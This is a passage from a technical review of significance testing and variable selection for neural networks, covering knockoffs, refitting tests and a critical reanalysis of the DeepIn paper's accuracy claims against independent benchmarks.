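
*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that, for continuous inputs, no test can decide in general whether a variable adds information to the others, even without selection. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every distribution in which the variable is irrelevant, its power is at most 5% for every distribution in which the variable matters, which is no better than declaring 5% of variables significant at random.

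In an extreme case, x4 could contain a copy of x3 in its tenth and later decimal places. Anyone who knew x4 exactly would also know x3, so x3 would add no information. But in any realistic sample, the data would look just as if x3 mattered. A test that has to allow for such cases can almost never show that x3 is significant.

DeepIn's theory rules these cases out by assuming that the relationships are smooth, so its p-values depend on that assumption and on the conditions about sample size and signal strength. Shah and Peters propose a test with weaker requirements. It predicts both the variable and the target from the other inputs, multiplies the two prediction errors for each observation, and checks whether the products average zero. The test is valid if the mean squared errors of the two estimated prediction functions, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/n. In the running example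 with independent standard normal inputs, the test can detect x3, for which the products average 1, but misses x1, whose symmetric effect makes them average 0.

### Knockoffs

The problem can also be solved if the distribution of the inputs is known. Knockoffs then control the false discovery rate without p-values. For every input, the analyst generates an artificial copy without looking at the target. Swapping any input with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and copies unchanged. This ensures that an irrelevant input and its copy are equally likely to look like the more important of the two.

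After training on the originals and the copies, the analyst gives each variable a score, which is the importance of the original minus that of the copy. Irrelevant variables are equally likely to have positive and negative scores, so the number of very negative scores indicates how many of the very positive ones are false. The stricter version of the method selects all variables with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

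(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q,

and q is the target for the false discovery rate. If 20 variables score above t and three score below −t, the ratio is 4/20, which meets a target of 20%. With a target of 5%, the method must select at least 20 variables or none at all, because the numerator is never below 1.

In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) first fed the original variables and their copies into an ordinary network, which controlled the false discovery rate but often found few or none of the relevant variables. DeepPINK instead connects each variable and its copy to a shared unit in front of the network, where the two compete directly. In simulations with 1,000 observations, up to 3,000 inputs and a target false discovery rate of 20%, DeepPINK's actual rate was at most 13% and its power was at least 95%. With 3,000 inputs, the ordinary network's power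 was 43% when the outcome was linear in the inputs and 31% when it was nonlinear.

DeepPINK did much worse in later tests in *GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026). Their method, GRIP2, puts a group penalty on the first-layer weights of each variable and each copy, and varies the strength and shape of the penalty during training. It measures a variable's importance by the average length of its weight block. The table shows results for HIV mutations that may cause resistance to seven drugs, with a target of 5%. Zou and Tian counted a selected mutation as correct if it appeared on an established list from virology.

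| Method | Power | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| Lasso (linear model) | 19.1% | 3.7% |
| SHAP on a trained network | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| DeepPINK | 0% | 0% |

DeepPINK selected nothing, although Lu and colleagues had used it to find 18 mutations for one of these drugs, all of them on the list. Their target was 20%. The stricter target requires at least 20 selections, which probably explains part of the difference. The lasso's power was close to GRIP2's, so a network adds little on these data. GRIP2's selections also varied between runs. In a typical pair, only about half of the mutations selected in either run were selected in both.

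The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the inputs. On smartphone sensor data, where Zou and Tian could only approximate the distribution, DeepPINK and the lasso frequently exceeded the target. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) generates knockoffs with diffusion models, which can learn more complicated distributions. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) changes the importance score instead. It records the strongest penalty at which each weight remains nonzero, which requires training the network many times. Nearly identical inputs remain a problem for all these methods, because each input's knockoff must then resemble it so closely that the two are hard to tell apart.

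*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) controls the false discovery rate without knockoffs. The method trains networks on separate parts of the data and uses the average gradient of the output with respect to each input. Sawaya proves that, for an irrelevant input, this gradient is approximately normally distributed when the number of inputs is much larger than the number of weighted sums that determine the target. The proof applies to networks at any fixed training step, so it does not assume that training has found the best weights. However, it requires the distribution of the inputs to stay the same under any rotation that leaves the relevant sums unchanged, which rules out binary inputs and many patterns of correlation. Sawaya also gives no guarantee of power.

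### Refitting without a variable

Another approach is to retrain the network without a variable and see whether it predicts held-out cases worse. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced this method, called leave-one-covariate-out inference, for prediction models in general. If the model selects its own variables, the selection also has to be rerun, as in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016), and the second selection can be quite different from the first.

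Dai and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks. When a variable is irrelevant, the best networks with and without it make the same predictions, so the difference between their losses becomes very small and varies little from case to case. If one network is trained slightly better than the other, the difference can then look significant. To prevent this, the test either adds noise to the differences or evaluates each network on a different set of held-out cases.

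The held-out set must also be small enough that sampling error is much larger than the error left after training. If the network's error falls like n^(−4/9), where n is the number of training cases, as for a function of five weighted sums with β = 2, the number of held-out cases must be small compared with n^(8/9). Ignoring constants, n^(8/9) is about 3,600 for 10,000 training cases. To make the result depend less on any one split, Dai and colleagues repeat the test on several random splits and combine the p-values.

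Refitting can test a group of inputs at once, such as a region of an image or two genes that are near copies. Neither gene appears to matter while the other is present, and testing them together solves this. But each group requires a new network for every split. Testing 139 genes one at a time on five splits would take 700 networks, including one full network per split. DeepIn's variable test needs only the fitted network and a second network for the inputs.

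### Earlier significance tests for networks

Tan and colleagues write that "none of the existing DNN-based methods conduct significance testing" on input variables or their combinations. This is wrong for input variables. The test by Dai and colleagues, which covers deep networks, appeared in 2021, five years before DeepIn.

Tests for shallower networks are older still. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) cites work by Zapranis and Refenes from 1999 and by White and Racine from 2001. Its own test averages the squared derivative of the network with respect to an input. In the running example with independent standard normal inputs, this average is 8 for x1, 1 for x3 and 0 for x4. The average depends only on the function the network computes, so it is the same for all weights that give that function. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and S-shaped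 activation functions.

Later papers avoid or simplify the mathematics. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) also uses gradients, but shuffles the data to estimate how large they would be by chance. It applies the test to the genetics of Parkinson's disease. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) tests all the weights of an input together, much as DeepIn tests a column of B.

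The claim is more plausible for learned features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to learned features, but this controls the false discovery rate across a whole list of features. DeepIn's feature test instead gives a p-value for a single feature.

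## Accuracy on real data compared with standard networks

Researchers can use real data to judge whether looking for the minimal structure raises or lowers accuracy, by comparing predictions on new cases. They can't use real data to confirm that a method has found that structure.

### DeepIn on four datasets

Tan and colleagues tested DeepIn on two regression tasks and two image collections, and ran each experiment ten times. The first regression task is to predict the scores of 295 people on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognition, from the 192 genes that remained after screening. The second is to predict how many comments a blog post will receive within 24 hours from 280 variables, using 52,397 examples. The table gives each method's PE, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets, and the percentage by which DeepIn's PE is lower. The networks with 10, 100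 and 150 features have a narrow first layer and no penalties.

| Method | PE, Alzheimer's data | DeepIn lower by | PE, blog data | DeepIn lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.431 (0.110) | 3.5% | 0.424 (0.011) | 14.3% |
| 10 features | 0.779 (0.175) | 46.6% | 0.401 (0.003) | 9.4% |
| 100 features | 0.539 (0.101) | 22.7% | 0.415 (0.007) | 12.5% |
| 150 features | 0.558 (0.083) | 25.4% | 0.417 (0.008) | 12.9% |
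| DFS | 0.811 (0.059) | 48.6% | 0.565 (0.024) | 35.7% |
| LassoNet | 0.610 (0.165) | 31.7% | 0.492 (0.023) | 26.2% |
| GCRNet | 0.446 (0.055) | 6.6% | 0.462 (0.005) | 21.3% |
| DeepIn | 0.416 (0.059) | – | 0.363 (0.004) | – |

On the Alzheimer's data, DeepIn's PE was only 0.015 lower than that of the standard network, which came second. If the ten runs were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On the scale of the cognitive test, the root mean square error was 2.30 points for DeepIn and 2.35 for the standard network. DeepIn also removed little, keeping 138 features of 139 genes on average. Both numbers varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 46 and 44.

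The networks with a narrow first layer did badly on these data. Tan and colleagues suggest that 295 samples are too few to train them, but a narrow layer usually leaves fewer weights to estimate, so a shortage of data should hurt the standard network more. If the next layer has 64 units, for example, a ten-feature network has 2,560 weights up to that layer, compared with 12,288 in a standard network. A shortage of data is also a hard way to explain the result for the network with 150 features. With a 64-unit layer after the narrow one, that network could compute everything the standard network can, yet its PE was 29% higher, probably because its training went wrong.

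*Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (2024) similarly attributes the lower accuracy of interpretable models in general more to inadequate training than to their structure. Its method trains a shallow network, equivalent to a mixture of linear models, under the guidance of a deep one, but the paper claims a "minimal compromise" on accuracy rather than a gain.

The result for the blog data is much clearer. DeepIn's PE was 0.061 lower than the standard network's, about 17 standard errors by the same rough calculation. DeepIn reduced the 280 variables to 31 and merged those into 11 features, with little variation between runs. The plain network with ten features achieved 38% of DeepIn's improvement in PE. In the first simulated setting, a narrow layer of the right width achieved at least 71% of DeepIn's improvement there, so the other parts of DeepIn matter more for the blog data. Those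 parts include dropping 249 variables, shrinking the network g, and possibly the ReQU activation function.

Selecting few variables does not by itself explain DeepIn's gain in accuracy. On the blog data, LassoNet kept 33 variables, about as many as DeepIn, but predicted worse than the standard network. Shrinkage may be the reason, since Tan and colleagues do not say in the main text of the DeepIn paper whether they retrained LassoNet on its selected variables, as Lemhadri and colleagues recommend.

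For both MNIST and FashionMNIST, Tan and colleagues trained the networks on 55,000 images, tuned the settings on 5,000 and tested the trained networks on 10,000. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Both collections have ten classes and 784 pixels per image.

| Method | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: pixels kept | FashionMNIST: accuracy | FashionMNIST: pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
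| Standard network | 95.8% | 784 | 88.7% | 784 |
| DFS | 95.3% | 431 | 87.9% | 470 |
| LassoNet | 95.1% | 413 | 84.1% | 541 |
| DeepIn | 97.3% | 457 | 89.2% | 716 |

DeepIn made 147 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images than the standard network on digits and 46 fewer on clothing. Both gains are larger than the variation between runs would explain, though the one on clothing is small. DeepIn merged the pixels it kept into 332 features for digits and 461 for clothing.

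DFS and LassoNet did worse than the standard network. Tan and colleagues think this is because methods that look for a few strong pixels miss the lines and shapes that many pixels form together. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks used in DFS and LassoNet can also combine the pixels those methods keep, and DFS kept almost as many digit pixels as DeepIn.

DeepIn's results also varied less from run to run than the standard network's, with a standard deviation about half as large or smaller on all four datasets. For someone who trains a single network, this may matter more than a small improvement in the average result.

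### The 30% reduction in error

The abstract of the DeepIn paper reports that DeepIn reduces error "by up to 30% on real-world datasets". The introduction gives reductions of 30.26% for the Alzheimer's data and 19.65% for the blog data, and names DFS, LassoNet and GCRNet as the methods DeepIn improved on. Averaging the reductions for those three methods gives 29.0% and 27.7%, which don't match the published figures. Averaging over all six competitors other than the standard network gives 30.27% and 19.66%, which match apart from rounding.

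On the Alzheimer's data, all six of these methods predicted worse than the standard network, so the headline figure leaves out DeepIn's strongest competitor. The 3.5% and 14.3% figures better show what DeepIn adds to ordinary deep learning. On the blog data, the strongest competitor was the network with ten features, and DeepIn's PE was 9.4% lower than that network's.

An average over competitors also depends on which ones it includes. Adding another method as poor as DFS would raise the average even if DeepIn's predictions stayed the same. The largest gain over a standard network was on MNIST, which the headline average does not include. There, the share of misclassified digits fell from 4.2% to 2.7%, a reduction of 35%.

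The averages for LassoNet and DFS on the Alzheimer's data may also leave out some runs. LassoNet kept 163.4444 genes on average, according to the paper, but an average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. The reported average is consistent with nine runs, so at least one of the ten is probably missing.

### Did the test samples help to choose the genes?

Screening the genes before training could matter more than any difference between the methods. Tan and colleagues describe the screening as part of preparing the data, but do not say in the main text whether they repeated it within each training set. If they screened once, on all 295 samples, then they used the test patients' scores to help choose the inputs, and every method's errors are too low.

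This effect can be very large. Suppose again that no gene had any real effect, and that the genes varied independently. The 192 genes with the strongest correlations in the full sample would then each have a chance correlation with the score of about 0.18, positive or negative, in both the training and the test patients. If these genes were added together, with the sign reversed for those with a negative correlation, their unrelated variation would largely cancel out while the chance correlations accumulated. The sum would account for about 87% of the variance in the test patients' scores.

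DeepIn accounts for about 58% of the variance on the real data, and the standard network for about 57%. (The reported errors imply that the squared targets average only 12.8, so the scores, which come from a 30-point test, must have had their mean subtracted. PE is then roughly the unexplained share of the variance.) Measurements of real genes overlap, which weakens the effect, but the effect alone could still produce this level of accuracy.

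Screening on all the samples would help every method, so it may not have changed their ranking. However, it would favor networks that keep many genes, because the chance signal is spread thinly over all 192. This could partly explain why DeepIn kept 139 genes. Repeating the screening inside each training set would settle the question and take little extra work.

### Accuracy mostly rose where the reduction was slight

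Xu and Yu also compared their narrow-layer network with a standard one on real data. The task was to predict the next day's highest and lowest temperatures in Seoul from 21 variables, using 7,750 records from the summers of 2013 to 2017. They trained on 80% of the records, tested on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. For the three classical methods, they reduced the inputs, then trained an ordinary network on the result. They chose the number of features each time by cross-validation on the training data.

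| Method | Mean squared error (standard deviation) | Features kept, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a narrow layer | 0.602 (0.043) | 19.6 |
| Standard network | 0.774 (0.116) | – |
| MAVE, then a network | 0.743 (0.159) | 19.25 |
| SAVE, then a network | 0.772 (0.161) | 20.6 |
| SIR, then a network | 1.324 (0.190) | 19.6 |

The narrow-layer network's error was 22% lower than the standard network's, but probably not because it dropped one or two of the 21 directions. MAVE dropped slightly more and lowered the error by only 4%, while SIR dropped as many as the narrow-layer network and raised the error by 71%. The extra linear layer may instead have changed the training, since gradient descent can find a different solution when two layers replace one. A network with 21 linear units, which discards nothing, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra layer alone. Xu and Yu included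 that width among the options for cross-validation but do not report its error separately.

Cross-validation could also have kept nearly every input because many records share a day. Five summers have at most 460 days, so each day has at least 16 records on average, from different weather stations. If the split was random, the training data contained similar records from the same day for most test records. Almost any input can then help the network match a test record to a day in the training data, which has little to do with forecasting a new day.

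Lemhadri and colleagues ran a stricter test of LassoNet, in which every selection method had to keep exactly 50 inputs. They then trained a network with one hidden layer on those inputs and measured its accuracy on the 20% of cases they had held out.

| Data | Cases | Inputs | Accuracy with all inputs | Accuracy with LassoNet's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 1,080 | 77 | 99.0% | 95.8% |
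| MNIST | 10,000 | 784 | 92.8% | 87.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 10,000 | 784 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Spoken letters (ISOLET) | 7,797 | 617 | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Photographs of objects (COIL-20) | 1,440 | 400 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Phone sensors (Activity) | 5,744 | 561 | 85.3% | 84.9% |

On all six datasets, LassoNet was less accurate than the network with all inputs. It misclassified about five more test cases on the sensor data and one or two more on the photographs, so discarding around 90% of the inputs reduced accuracy only slightly on these datasets. On the spoken letters, the error rate more than doubled. LassoNet still did at least as well as the three other selection methods on every dataset, and Lemhadri and colleagues had treated the accuracy of the network with all inputs as an upper bound from the start.

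Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the size of the networks. Lemhadri and colleagues allowed at most four thirds as many hidden units as inputs, or about 67 units for 50 inputs. If they applied the same rule to the full MNIST images, that network could have had up to 1,045 units.

The two sets of results differ partly because the experiments had different aims. The sizes of DeepIn and the narrow-layer network were chosen by error on held-out data, so the reduction could stop once accuracy fell. LassoNet had to reach 50 inputs however much accuracy it lost. Choosing the size by accuracy usually gives a mild reduction, which leaves a reader with 138 features of 139 genes or 461 features of 716 pixels.

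Feature counts this large may not restrict a network. A standard first layer with 64 units reduces its inputs to 64 weighted sums, so placing 138 features in front of it doesn't limit what it can compute. The features would restrict the layer only if it had more than 138 units, or more than 332 and 461 units for the two image collections. DeepIn's gains on these datasets may therefore come more from ReQU or from the shrinkage of the weights, which tends to make a network's function smoother, than from a smaller representation.

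Of the real datasets on which anyone has compared DeepIn with a standard network, the blog data are the only one where it produced both a much smaller structure and better predictions. Eleven features are a real restriction for a network of any ordinary width, 31 variables are few enough to read through, and accuracy improved clearly. Tan and colleagues also report that DeepIn selected the same variables more consistently across the ten runs than its competitors did.

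### How demanding the baselines are

Tan and colleagues used the same network architecture for all methods on each dataset. This keeps the comparison simple, but they did not tune the size of the standard network, while they did tune DeepIn's four penalties on validation data. Penalties often improve predictions by shrinking weights, even when they remove nothing from the network, so a standard network with tuned weight decay would have been a fairer baseline.

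DeepIn reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.8% for the standard network, but the standard network seems to have been weak. Fully connected networks commonly reach about 98% on this dataset, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, exceed 99%. A better-tuned ordinary network would probably have beaten both. For the image data, Tan and colleagues compared DeepIn only with fully connected networks, which someone working with images would be unlikely to choose.

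On the two regression tasks, the comparison lacks the methods that analysts normally use for tables of data, most importantly boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A recent ready-made network would also have been a natural choice. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 real datasets, chosen from 1,053, and found that modern networks such as TabM and RealMLP predict about as well as boosted trees or better. On small datasets, so do foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and need little or no training on a new one.

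Plain fully connected networks also benefit most from discarding inputs. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* added columns of random noise to real datasets and compared how quickly different models got worse. Performance fell more on average for fully connected networks than for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. A transformer designed for tables was about as robust as XGBoost, perhaps because its attention mechanism can filter out useless columns. Variable selection may therefore improve a plain network considerably but add little to a modern one.

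As of December 2026, no outside group seems to have published a test of DeepIn. The paper's data statement lists sources for the four datasets but no code. A replication could start with the blog data, where the claim is strongest, and add comparisons with boosted trees, a tuned standard network, and DeepIn with its penalties set to zero.

### What independent benchmarks found

The 2023 benchmark offers the best outside evidence on whether selecting inputs helps a neural network. It added extra columns to 12 real datasets until the extra columns made up half or three quarters of the total. Each selection method then chose as many columns as the original data had, and a newly trained network predicted the target from them. The table gives average ranks among ten options for a fully connected network when half the columns were extra. Lower is better.

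| Extra columns | No selection | LassoNet | Linear test of each input | Random forest | XGBoost | Deep Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 8.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Noisy copies of real columns | 8.0 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Products of real columns | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Deep Lasso, the method introduced with the benchmark, penalizes how strongly the loss responds to each input instead of the weights attached to that input.

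Selecting columns greatly improved accuracy when the extra columns were noise. On a hand-gesture dataset with three quarters of its columns random, a network without selection was 41.7% accurate, compared with 47.5% for LassoNet and 61.0% for a network using columns chosen by a random forest. With half the columns random, LassoNet was more accurate than the network without selection on all 12 datasets.

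The benefit largely disappeared when the extra columns were products of real ones, which are redundant but still informative. LassoNet then improved the network on six datasets, made it worse on five and left one unchanged. Inputs that people collect for a reason are usually more like these columns than like random numbers, so although removing them makes a model easier to read, it may not make the model more accurate.

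The most recent benchmark is larger but includes no selector built into a neural network. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 selection methods and random choice on 71 real datasets. Five models, from linear regression to the current foundation model TabICLv2, predicted the target from the chosen inputs. Random forests and single decision trees gave some of the most accurate predictions. The F-test, which measures the linear effect of each input on its own, was among the top four for accuracy. It was also the most stable, meaning that it selected the most similar inputs when the data were resampled.

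The F-test does well on real tables even though it misses variables with no linear effect, such as x1 and x2 in the running example with symmetric inputs. This suggests that few real targets depend on such variables. Networks that learn joint effects may therefore gain less on typical tables than on examples designed to need them.

One method in *SelectArena* looks for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the target. This is close to a minimal sufficient set, which by definition excludes noise. But when Schäfer and colleagues added columns of noise to the data, the method kept a larger share of noise than random choice did. They suspect that it concentrates on removing redundant variables, which are common in real data. A column of noise does not duplicate any other column, so it can survive while useful near-copies are removed.

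The choice of selection method mattered more than the choice of model. With TabICLv2, the best and worst methods differed by 15.8 percentage points in how much they improved on random selection. For any one selection method, the five models differed by at most 5.4 points. A powerful model cannot recover information that a poor selection has discarded. Schäfer and colleagues compare all results with random selection of the same number of inputs, not with using every input, so their scores rank the selection methods but can't show whether selecting inputs was worthwhile.

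### Learning directions without removing them

The strongest results for a method that learns weighted sums come from outside neural networks. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, start from a kernel method. An ordinary kernel method treats all inputs alike when it measures how similar two cases are. Theirs learns which directions matter:

1. Fit the kernel method to the data.
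2. Compute the average gradient outer product, which records how steeply the predictions change in each direction.
3. Use this matrix to stretch the inputs along steep directions and compress them along flat ones.
4. Repeat, usually no more than ten times, and keep the version that predicts validation data best.

In a comparison with 31 other methods on 300 datasets, xRFM was the most accurate on the 100 regression tasks and ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. The other methods included boosted trees, tuned networks and a foundation model. These baselines are far stronger than those in the DeepIn paper, although xRFM's developers ran the comparison themselves.

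xRFM was clearly better on the regression tasks than a kernel method that doesn't learn directions. DeepIn lacks a comparison like this, which is close to testing similar models with and without a learned representation. But xRFM also uses a wider choice of kernels and splits large datasets into parts. These changes explain some of its accuracy, because xRFM beat even an earlier version that learned directions.

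Unlike DeepIn, xRFM can compress unimportant directions without setting them to zero. A weak variable can keep a small influence, so the method avoids the risk of deleting something useful, but its explanation is less definite. On California house prices, Beaglehole and colleagues can report that longitude has the largest weight, but they cannot conclude from a small weight that a variable plays no part.

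Splitting the data allows xRFM to give different explanations for different cases. In one simulated example, the target depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive, and on x9, x11 and x13 otherwise. A single matrix B would have to keep all seven variables for every case, which is more than are needed to explain any one prediction. xRFM splits the data on x0 and then finds the three relevant variables on each side.
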